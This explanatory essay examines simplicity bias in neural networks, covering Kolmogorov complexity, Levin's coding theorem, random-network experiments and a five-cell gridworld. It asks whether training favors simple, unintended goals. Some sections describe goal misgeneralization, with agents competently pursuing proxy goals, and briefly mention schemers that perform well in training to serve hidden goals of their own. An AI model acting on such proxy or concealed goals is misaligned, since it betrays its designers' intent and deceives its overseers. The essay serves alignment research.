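# Simplicity bias in neural networks and what it implies about the goals they learn

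## Networks, functions, policies and objectives

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions. A function is simple here if it has a short description. The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Simplicity bias bears on the question of why networks generalize, meaning that they perform well on inputs they were not trained on. Modern networks mostly do generalize, even though they usually have many more adjustable numbers than training examples, and classical learning theory predicts that such models will memorize their data and fail on new inputs. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) write in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that countless settings of those numbers give zero training error, only some of them generalize, and the usual training method keeps finding ones that do.

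Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, proposed that networks are biased toward simple functions even before training, and that this helps them generalize because real-world regularities also tend to be simple. The survey *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that the explanations it covers all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly. It also finds that the newer explanations lack a proof connecting simplicity to generalization, which the classical theory had for its own notion of simplicity.

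Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, make a large inference from this fact about functions to a claim about goals. They reason that if training favors simple functions, then training an agent will favor simple goals, and the simplest goal that does well in training may be one that nobody intended.

### Parameters and the functions they compute

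A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and another number called its bias (unrelated to simplicity bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Once their values are set, the network computes a single function from inputs to outputs.

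Training begins with random initialization, which sets every parameter to a random value, often drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then repeatedly takes a small batch of training examples, measures the network's error on them, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions.

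SGD operates on parameters, while generalization is a property of the function the network computes. The parameter-function map, as Valle Pérez and colleagues call it, takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with that setting. It also turns a probability distribution over parameters into one over functions. If θ is drawn at random, P(f) is the probability that the resulting function is f. This distribution is called the prior over functions because it does not yet take any training data into account.

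### A row of five cells

A hypothetical agent occupies one cell in a row of five, and one of the other cells holds a green square. At each step the agent moves left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. When it reaches the square, it receives a reward and the episode ends. In training, the agent starts in various cells, but the green square is always in the rightmost cell.

The agent can occupy any of five cells and the square any of the remaining four, so there are 20 states with the two apart. A policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does. Here a deterministic policy assigns "left" or "right" to each of the 20 states, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies. Training covers only the four states with the square at the right end, and in all four the agent has to go right. A policy can assign any actions to the other 16 states without affecting its training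 performance, so 2^16 = 65,536 policies fit the training data perfectly.

Two of these 65,536 policies have short names, "always go right" and "go toward the green square". They agree in the ten states where the square is to the agent's right and disagree in the ten where it is to the left. Only "go toward the green square" reaches the square from every starting position. Nearly all the others go left in some states and right in others, with no clear pattern outside the four training states.

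When several policies earn the same reward in training, the training data don't determine which one the network learns. That depends on the network's architecture, the distribution of its initial parameters, how SGD updates them, or chance. Researchers call the systematic part of this influence inductive bias. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two parameter settings both do well on the training data but differ on new data, and inductive bias and random effects determine which one training produces. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, argues that predicting which of several models will emerge when all behave identically in training requires studying inductive biases, which nobody understands very well.

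If training had no bias and picked uniformly among the 65,536 policies, it would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of picking one of the two named ones, and the agent would almost certainly move haphazardly once the square was somewhere else. Real agents are often more orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes that held one object at a time. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. A single score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. The training objective did not require the agents to rank objects consistently.

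### Why many parameter settings give the same function

The five-cell agent could be controlled by a small network with ten inputs, five for the agent's position and five for the square's, one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, and one output whose sign means right or left. This network has 121 parameters, each of which can vary continuously, but there are at most 1,048,576 policies. The parameter-function map must therefore send enormous numbers of parameter settings to the same policy.

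Part of the redundancy comes from symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the algebra. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a reordering of the hidden neurons. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before σ has the same effect as reordering after it, so σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x). Undoing the reordering in W₂ restores the original output.

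Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the network's function unchanged. For a layer of d neurons, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! equivalent orderings and d free scaling factors. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the attention mechanism compares "queries" with "keys". Zhao and colleagues show that a compensating change to the key weights cancels any invertible linear change to the query weights.

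The five-cell network's action also depends only on the sign of its output, so a small change to the parameters will usually leave the action unchanged in all 20 states. Each policy the network can compute therefore occupies a whole region of parameter space, and P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters fall in the region for f.

This redundancy does not by itself favor any function. The reordering symmetry, for instance, repeats every region the same number of times, so it does not change their relative sizes. Valle Pérez and colleagues list redundancy among the conditions for simplicity bias because P(f) can vary only where many settings produce the same function. Redundancy does not determine whether P(f) does vary or which functions it favors.

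### Reward, goal and proxy

The training reward is the quantity that training increases. A goal, or objective, is what the agent's behavior is directed at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in the bottle, although nothing inside the cap searches for ways to do so.

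Some trained networks might carry out such a search, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the training of these networks as two nested optimizations. Training looks for parameters θ that maximize the expected score of the policy π_θ on the training objective. The policy maximizes the expected score on whatever objective θ encodes (they assume, for simplicity, that it does so optimally). The encoded objective enters the outer optimization only through the policy, so two objectives that produce the same behavior in training receive the same reward. Suppose that the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and that the lamp lights ten seconds later. An agent whose objective is button presses and an agent whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

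So goals and policies do not correspond one to one. In the five cells, "always go right" works equally well for the goal of reaching the right-hand end and the goal of choosing "right" as often as possible.

Authors also differ over what it takes to have a goal. For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer's objective is explicitly represented inside the system. They call the objective that an observer could infer from the system's behavior its "behavioral objective". Shah and colleagues rely on behavior alone. By their definition, an agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent represents or desires that goal. This weaker sense is enough to describe what agents do in unfamiliar situations. Arguments about how many bits it takes to encode a goal require the stronger sense, in which the system contains a representation of the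 goal.

A proxy goal is a goal that earned reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal, but that differs from it in other situations. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy for reaching the green square. If the square is in cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 4, an agent with the proxy goal walks to cell 5 and stays there. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports it in several video games, including CoinRun, where agents trained with a coin at the right end of each level ran to the right end when the coin was somewhere else.

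The word "competent" in that definition excludes failures that are only a loss of ability. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that other researchers had rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, alongside a bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully steered past every obstacle to follow the bot and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations included the penalties.

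Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that it can happen even when the designers have specified the goal perfectly. The five-cell agent, for example, is rewarded only for reaching the square. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. They think both conditions are easy to meet and that the outcome therefore depends mostly on inductive bias.

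### From random parameters to goals in four links

Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, partly because a proxy may use features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favor. They cite, among other work, Valle Pérez and colleagues, who studied classifiers and randomly drawn parameters. Drawing conclusions from that study about the goals of a trained agent requires four separate claims.

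1. Random parameters favor simple functions. P(f) is larger for functions that are simple by some stated measure, and Valle Pérez and colleagues hold that it falls off exponentially as complexity grows. The measure has to be independent of P(f). Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, warns against using "simpler" to mean little more than "more probable beforehand", a usage that would make this link true by definition. In the five cells, the link asserts that a random network is likelier to compute "always go right" than any given patternless policy.

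2. Training keeps that preference. Let U be the set of functions that fit the training data and P(U) their total prior probability. In its strong form the link asserts that SGD arrives at a function f in U with probability close to P(f)/P(U), as if one had kept drawing random parameters until some draw happened to fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues adopt an informal assumption to this effect, namely that SGD samples the zero-error region of parameter space close to uniformly. The odds between "always go right" and "go toward the green square" would then be the same after training as before it. A weaker form asserts only that simpler functions remain the likelier ones.

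3. The preference carries over to agents' policies. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled examples, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning affects what it sees next by what it does. The link asserts that training favors simple policies all the same. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost any training process to have a simplicity bias and therefore to favor compressed policies. For a single long maze, a list of every turn takes many bits to write down, and a general procedure for finding a way through mazes may take fewer. Strong enough pressure toward short descriptions could then produce the general procedure from training on that one maze.

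4. A preference for simple policies is a preference for simple goals. The link asserts that when one policy is simpler than another, the goal behind it is simpler too, so that whatever favors the first policy also favors the first goal. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris observe that talk of "simplicity priors" has usually referred to the simplicity of a goal in isolation, and not to that of all the weights involved in pursuing it. According to this link the two go together. If "reach the right-hand end" is a simpler goal than "reach the green square", then training on the five cells should tend to produce the agent that walks to the right-hand end.

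## Why random parameters should yield simple functions

An argument from algorithmic information theory supports the claim that random parameters favor simple functions. This theory studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The argument puts an upper limit on how probable a complex function can be, and it applies to many systems besides neural networks.

### Kolmogorov complexity

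Here are two strings of 20 bits:

01010101010101010101

01101000111001011101

A program for the upper string could be "print 01 ten times". The lower one looks like a record of coin flips, and it seems to have no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops, on a reference machine (a universal computer or programming language). Switching machines changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. For strings this short, that constant can be larger than any difference in complexity between them. For a million-bit version of the alternating string, the program needs only a bigger repeat count, which takes about 20 bits to write, while a typical record of a million coin flips needs a program of about a million bits.

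Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n−k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings has a complexity below n−k. For example, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

No general method computes K(x). Running every program in order of length until one outputs x fails because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify all of them in advance. A short program that has run for a year without stopping might still output x. Finding a program for x therefore shows only that K(x) is no greater than that program's length.

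In practice, researchers use computable approximations, written K̃(x). *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) mostly uses a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. It counts the new patterns found when reading the string forward and then backward, averages the two counts, and multiplies the average by log₂ of the string's length. A string of all 0s or all 1s scores just log₂ of its length. The alternating string above scores about 13 and the irregular one about 30. Lempel–Ziv complexity detects repetition but misses other kinds of regularity. For example, the digits of π score as if they were random, even though a short program can print them.

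Listing a function's outputs in a fixed order turns the function into a string, so these measures apply to functions too. A policy for the five cells becomes a string of 20 bits, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "left".

### Levin's coding theorem

Ray Solomonoff studied how likely a universal computer is to produce each output when it runs a random program. Suppose coin flips supply the program bit by bit, and no valid program is the beginning of another. Then a given program of length l has probability 2^(−l), and the probability P(x) of an output x is the sum of the probabilities of all programs that produce it. The shortest of these programs has length K(x), so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

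Leonid Levin proved that P(x) is not much larger than that either:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

Here O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. The upper limit is the surprising part of Levin's theorem, because it means that a string with no short program cannot have so many long ones that their probabilities add up to something large. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that a string that many programs produce also has a short program. Apart from the constant, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, so a string with K = 30 is about a million times less likely than a string with K = 10.

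### From random programs to random parameters

Levin's theorem is about a universal computer running a random program, so it does not apply directly to a neural network with random parameters. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for any computable map from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network's parameter-function map, the inputs are the parameter settings θ, rounded to a finite number of digits, and the outputs are functions f. The derivation shows how to write a short program for any high-probability function.

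1. Write a program that goes through every parameter setting, works out which function each one gives, and tallies P(f) for every function. The program needs a description of the map, M, and a number n that fixes how many settings there are. It might take longer than the age of the universe to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length.

2. Use the tallies to build a code that gives probable functions short code words. A standard construction, the Shannon–Fano–Elias code, gives f a code word of about 1 + log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function with probability 1/1,024 gets 11 bits, and one with probability 2^(−100) gets 101.

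3. Add the code word for f to the program. The two together pick out f, so K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(M) + K(n) + O(1).

4. Rearrange this to get P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + K(n) + O(1)). If M and n have much shorter descriptions than a typical f, the extra terms hardly matter, and the ceiling on P(f) depends almost entirely on K(f).

To get a formula they could use, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with K̃ and absorbed the leftover terms into two constants, a and b, which depend on the map but not on f:

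P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b)

This is the simplicity-bias bound. Unlike the inequality in step 4, it is a conjecture about how real maps behave. Dingle and colleagues set *b* to zero by default and choose *a* so that the ceiling for the most complex output equals one divided by the number of outputs. They tested the bound on how RNA strands 55 units long fold into shapes. For these strands *a* was 0.32, so ten more points of complexity lower the ceiling about ninefold. The predicted ceiling fit the RNA data well and also worked for models of the body's daily clock, financial trading and plant growth.

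### Do neural networks meet the conditions?

The derivation requires M to be simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a complex map, built from a 32-by-32 table of random +1s and −1s. The map multiplies a list of 32 bits by this table, then turns each of the 32 results into a 1 if it is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but the probable outputs were no simpler than the others. The table takes about 1,024 bits to describe and an output only 32, so the table's random entries determined which outputs were common. When the researchers instead made each row a shifted copy of the one above, simplicity bias appeared, provided the top row was very simple.

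That map resembles a layer of a neural network with fixed random weights. In the parameter-function map M, however, the weights are the input, so they add nothing to the description of M. Describing M only requires specifying how to put a list of parameters into a given architecture and evaluate the network on every possible input. Valle Pérez and colleagues reason that for a network with d binary inputs, the length of this description grows only logarithmically with d. Listing a typical function's outputs takes 2^d bits, which is 128 bits for seven inputs and more than a billion for 30. For large enough d, the map is therefore far simpler than a typical function.

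The five-cell network is too small for this argument, because a policy takes only 20 bits to list and a program describing the network would almost certainly be longer. Image classifiers raise a different problem. If f is a labeling of 1,000 particular photographs, the photographs are part of M, and they take far more bits than the labels. The derivation then limits P(f) only by how complex the labels are given the photographs.

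Dingle and colleagues list four more conditions, two of which are redundancy and a large number of outputs. Redundancy means having many more inputs than outputs, as networks with surplus parameters do. The number of outputs is also large for networks, since even one with seven binary inputs has 2^128 possible functions. They found the bias much less clear in RNA strands about ten units long, which have few possible shapes.

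The map must also be nonlinear, because a linear map sends equally many inputs to every output it can reach and so cannot favor any of them. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, the map must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π, which have short programs but high Lempel–Ziv scores. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this the least understood condition. As evidence that networks meet it, they report finding no function with both a high probability and a high Lempel–Ziv score.

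A map can be simple, nonlinear and many-to-one and still show no simplicity bias. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, discuss the formula x_{k+1} = μx_k(1 − x_k), which turns each number in a sequence into the next. They start from a random number between 0 and 1, then record a 1 for each number in the sequence that is at least 0.5 and a 0 for each that is smaller. When μ is close to 4, the strings show no simplicity bias because no group of them is much more likely than the rest. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* concludes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

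Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore claim only that if a network's map is biased, the bias will follow the bound. Separate evidence is needed to show that the map is biased. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that it is biased for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If a perceptron has d binary inputs, no bias term and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^d − 1. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128, while all the functions that output 1 for exactly 64 combinations share another 1/128.

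Mingard and colleagues also point out that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice. Initialization also matters. Pakman and colleagues cite work in which pushing networks toward "chaotic" behavior weakened the bias and worsened generalization.

### Why some simple functions are still improbable

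Levin's theorem sets a lower limit on the probability of x because a universal computer can run the shortest program for x, whatever that program is. A network's parameters cannot encode an arbitrary program, so a function with a very short program may need an unlikely arrangement of weights, and the derivation allows its probability to be tiny.

In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Mingard gives the identity function, which copies a string of input bits to the output, as an example of a very simple function that occupies little of parameter space. A program can state the copying rule once and apply it at every position, but a fully connected network needs suitable weights for each position separately. Mingard agrees in the same comments that the research shows that functions with a large share of parameter space are simple, but not the converse.

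Mingard expects such exceptions to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why they cannot account for much of the total probability. The further an output lies below the ceiling, the simpler the inputs that produce it, and most inputs are complex. In a network, only unusually regular parameter settings would produce the exceptions. Dingle and colleagues therefore expect a function obtained from random parameters to lie fairly close to the ceiling, at least on a logarithmic scale, whereas a function picked at random from the list of all possible functions will often lie far below it.

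The bound also limits the probability of each function separately. There can be about 2^k functions of complexity k, so if a = 1 and every function had the highest probability the bound allows, the functions at each level of complexity would have about the same total probability. A random network could be much more likely to compute "always go right" than any particular patternless policy, and still compute a patternless policy most of the time.

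Comparing the upper bounds for two functions also doesn't show which function is more probable. If "always go right" is simpler than "go toward the green square", it has the higher upper bound, but each policy's actual probability could be anywhere below its own bound. Dingle and colleagues use complexities to predict which of two outputs is more likely. This is a useful rule of thumb for many maps, but it does not follow from the inequality.

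### Does "simple" just mean "probable"?

Carlsmith, working from a summary of the result, suspects in a footnote that it is nearly trivial, because the code in step 2 of the derivation comes from the probabilities. Someone who knows the distribution over parameters, whatever it is, can devise a code that gives its likely outcomes short descriptions. Calling a function simple would then be another way of calling it probable. Carlsmith adds that Mingard considers the result non-trivial, but Carlsmith does not yet see why.

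Belrose and Pope make a related point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, responding to the argument that training will favor schemers, models that perform well in training as a means to a long-term goal of their own, because schemers can have simpler goals. They write that "simple" can reasonably be defined as having a short description. If the description language gives likely hypotheses short encodings, simple hypotheses are likely by construction. But then we can't conclude that a hypothesis is likely just because it seems intuitively simple.

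One reply is that Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the codebook as well as the code word. Suppose someone rigs a random process so that half the time it outputs one patternless function g of 20 binary inputs. A code built from that process gives g a code word of only two bits. But a description of the process has to list g's 2^20 outputs, which takes about a million bits, so g's Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is still about a million bits.

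The codebook for a neural network can be much shorter. If a program describing a network with 20 binary inputs takes 10,000 bits, then every function with a probability above 2^(−1,000) has a complexity of at most about 11,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of the functions on 20 binary inputs are that simple, so almost every function has a probability of at most 2^(−1,000). The measure of complexity used here is defined without reference to the network. Carlsmith's objection fails when the map from parameters to functions is simple compared with its outputs.

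But the same derivation covers a network that can compute only constant functions, so it cannot by itself explain why useful networks generalize. It also concerns functions with a short program, which may not be the ones a person would call simple.

A separate reply rests on measurements. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared P(f) in a small network with several measures of complexity that they could calculate without knowing P(f). These included Lempel–Ziv complexity, the size of a simplified logical formula for the function, how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output, and entropy, which here measures how evenly the outputs divide between 0 and 1. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the other measures gave similar results. This result isn't true by definition, and Carlsmith accepts that findings of this kind are more substantive.

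However, these findings are about particular measures, and different measures can rank the policies at issue differently. With the 20 states of the five cells ordered by the agent's position and then the square's, "always go right" is a string of twenty 1s, and "go toward the green square" is 11110111001100010000. The table compares these two policies with the irregular string from the start of this section, read as a policy.

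| Policy | Entropy | Lempel–Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0 | 4.3 |
| Go toward the green square | 1.00 | 21.6 |
| Irregular string | 0.99 | 30.3 |

"Always go right" is the simplest policy by both measures. "Go toward the green square" is much simpler than the irregular policy by Lempel–Ziv complexity, but slightly more complex by entropy, because it goes left exactly as often as it goes right.

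Kolmogorov complexity is also a doubtful description of the bias that researchers have measured. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* argues that the relevant measure covers only some ways of compressing a function, and Mingard agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure. Belrose, who has been studying the sense in which networks favor simple functions, would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

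## What randomly initialized networks actually compute

The simplicity-bias bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it doesn't show whether a network with random parameters computes some functions more often than others. Researchers test this by drawing random parameters many times and examining the resulting functions.

### A network with seven binary inputs

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. Each function is a list of 128 outputs, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They then drew random parameters between ten million and ten billion times, from several bell-curve and uniform distributions, and counted how often each function appeared.

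Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in 10^18. Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions closely followed Zipf's law, with the function at rank r having a probability of about 1/(r ln 2^128), or 1/(89r). The most likely function then has a probability of about 1 percent, and the thousandth is a thousand times less likely. The choice of parameter distribution made little difference. If the law holds down to the last function, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can measure only about ten of those, and the rest is extrapolation.

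Zipf's law also has a long tail. By the same extrapolation, the ten billion most likely functions account for only about 27 percent of the total probability, so most draws produce a function too rare to appear twice.

The functions that came up often had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures the number of new patterns in a string. For example, a function of three binary inputs can be written as a string of eight outputs. The count moves through the string from left to right and ends a word as soon as the current stretch could not have been copied from earlier in the string. The function that copies its last input is 01010101, which splits into 0 | 1 | 010101, because each digit after the first two repeats the one two places before it. The function that outputs the majority of its inputs is 00010111, which splits into 0 | 001 | 011 | 1. Reading backward also gives three words for the first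 function and four for the second. Multiplying by log₂ 8 = 3 gives complexities of 9 and 12.

Valle Pérez and colleagues excluded from their comparison any function that appeared only once in 10^8 draws, because its true probability may be far below 10^(−8). They also found that adding ReLU layers beyond two hidden layers shifted the sampled functions toward lower complexity.

For a more realistic test, the researchers drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded how each one labeled 1,000 small photographs. A sample of 250 is too small to measure probabilities by counting repeats, so they estimated each labeling's probability with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. They measured each labeling's complexity by the share of photographs for which a very similar input gets a different label. The more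 probable labelings were less complex by this measure, as simplicity bias predicts.

### Lopsided functions and insensitive functions

Proofs show that random networks favor two more specific properties. One is low entropy, which means giving nearly all inputs the same output. For the perceptron, this preference follows from the theorem that Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019. In their proof, they draw the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. With seven input bits, there are 128 equally likely ways to choose the signs. Whatever the sizes are, each choice makes the perceptron output 1 for a different number of inputs, so each number has a probability of 1/128. Only seven of the functions that a perceptron can compute output 1 for exactly one input, and they share that probability. Far more functions output 1 for about half the inputs, so each of those is much less likely on average.

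A perceptron can also control the agent in the five cells. Suppose it has one weight for each position of the agent and one for each position of the square, with no bias term, and the agent moves right when the two weights for the current state add up to more than zero. If all ten weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the policy depends only on how the agent's five weights and the negatives of the square's five weights rank from lowest to highest. The 3,628,800 possible rankings are equally likely. "Always go right" results from 17,280 of them, a probability of 1 in 210. "Go toward the green square" results from 162, a probability of 1 in 22,400.

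Random weights therefore produce "always go right" about 107 times as often as the other policy. Both policies are much more likely than they would be under a uniform choice among all policies, which would give each a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. But this perceptron can't compute most of those policies, so the exact figures don't apply to networks with hidden layers.

Hidden layers probably don't remove the preference for lopsided functions. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks the bias toward low entropy grows with each added ReLU layer. They also found that functions with the same entropy were not equally likely. Among perceptron functions that output 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, the most likely included simple patterns such as strict alternation, although even these were much less likely than the most likely functions overall.

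The other property is insensitivity to changes in the input. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For a typical function among all possible functions, flipping randomly chosen bits of a string one after another changes its class after two flips on average. For a random network, the number of flips grows in proportion to n. In simulations with two hidden layers it was about n/3, or about 330 flips for 1,000 bits. The nearest string in the other class is, on average, at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away when n is large. For 1,000 bits that is about five flips, compared with one for a typical function.

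De Palma and colleagues give a rough argument for this behavior. The sign of the network's output determines the class. Let Q be the variance of that output across random networks. Flipping one input bit changes the output by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes were independent, h flips would produce a total change with variance 4hQ/n, which reaches Q after n/4 flips. With fewer flips, the total change is usually too small to reverse the output's sign.

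Insensitivity to bit flips is a stricter requirement than having a short program. Parity, which outputs whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has a very short program, but flipping any bit of the input changes its output. De Palma and colleagues show that the probability that a random network computes parity shrinks exponentially as n grows.

They also note that the constants in their results depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, the distance to the nearest string in the other class still grows with n in the same way, but it can shrink exponentially as the network gets deeper.

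### Which components produce the bias

Most of this early work used ReLU, so it could not show whether neural networks in general favor simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many architectures with random weights and concluded that neural networks in general do not. Most of these networks had two continuous inputs, so the researchers could draw each function as a grayscale picture, with brightness showing the output.

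Their main measure of complexity comes from Fourier analysis, which rewrites such a picture as a sum of waves. If a_k is the strength of the waves with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency weighted by strength:

C = Σ k·a_k / Σ a_k

C is low for a picture that fades gradually from dark to light and high for one that looks like television static. The researchers also measured Lempel–Ziv complexity and the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function. All these measures correlated closely.

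Virtually every random ReLU network computed a function of low complexity, whatever its depth and the scale of its weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose dramatically as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Weight scale doesn't have this effect in ReLU networks because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 3 only multiplies its output by 3. The same change makes a tanh neuron's curve steeper, and with large enough weights the curve approaches a step.

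Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low for every activation function. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying signals by one another, as transformers do in attention layers, raised complexity. The number of neurons per layer had no effect.

Teney and colleagues also built a network out of sine waves, with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like noise. It could be trained to fit data, but it was useless in practice because it had no bias toward any of the functions that fit. The simplicity bias reported in 2018 and 2019 is therefore a property of particular designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that these designs became popular because real-world data contain so many simple patterns.

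An architecture's bias at initialization also affected what it learned. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by a fixed number. A ReLU network learned the rule when the labels alternated slowly as the sum increased. When they alternated faster, it still fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations learned every version after the researchers scaled up the activations enough to favor more complex functions.

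Another task more closely resembles the problem of proxy goals. Each input showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band, and in training both the digit and the color predicted the correct answer. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the color, which had the simpler relation to the answer, while those biased toward intermediate complexity used the digit more. The training data were the same, so whether a network used the intended feature or the shortcut depended partly on its architecture.

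### Order, chaos and generalization

Networks favor simple functions and they generalize, but something other than the simplicity bias might explain why they generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias and measuring the effect. They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons. To vary the bias, they drew the weights from a bell curve and increased its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

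Increasing σ_w moves a deep tanh network from an "ordered" regime to a "chaotic" one. In the ordered regime, the signals from two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow with each layer, so similar inputs can easily get different outputs.

The researchers estimated the prior by sampling 100 million parameter settings. At σ_w = 1, it resembled the prior of a ReLU network. Increasing σ_w weakened the preference for simple functions, but the researchers estimated that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The same increase barely affected a ReLU network.

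This bias toward simple functions was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex ones. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), the roughly 2^K functions of complexity K have a total probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K), which is the same at every level of complexity only when α = 1. When α = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each one is individually far less likely than a function of complexity 20.

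In the measurements, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity when σ_w = 1, but nearly all of it was on complex functions when σ_w = 8. So whether a random network is likely to compute a simple function depends on how steeply P(f) falls as complexity rises, and a modest change in that slope can reverse the answer.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples a network currently gets wrong, and trained from 1,000 random initializations for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones. Picking uniformly among the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fit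 the training data did no better than guessing.

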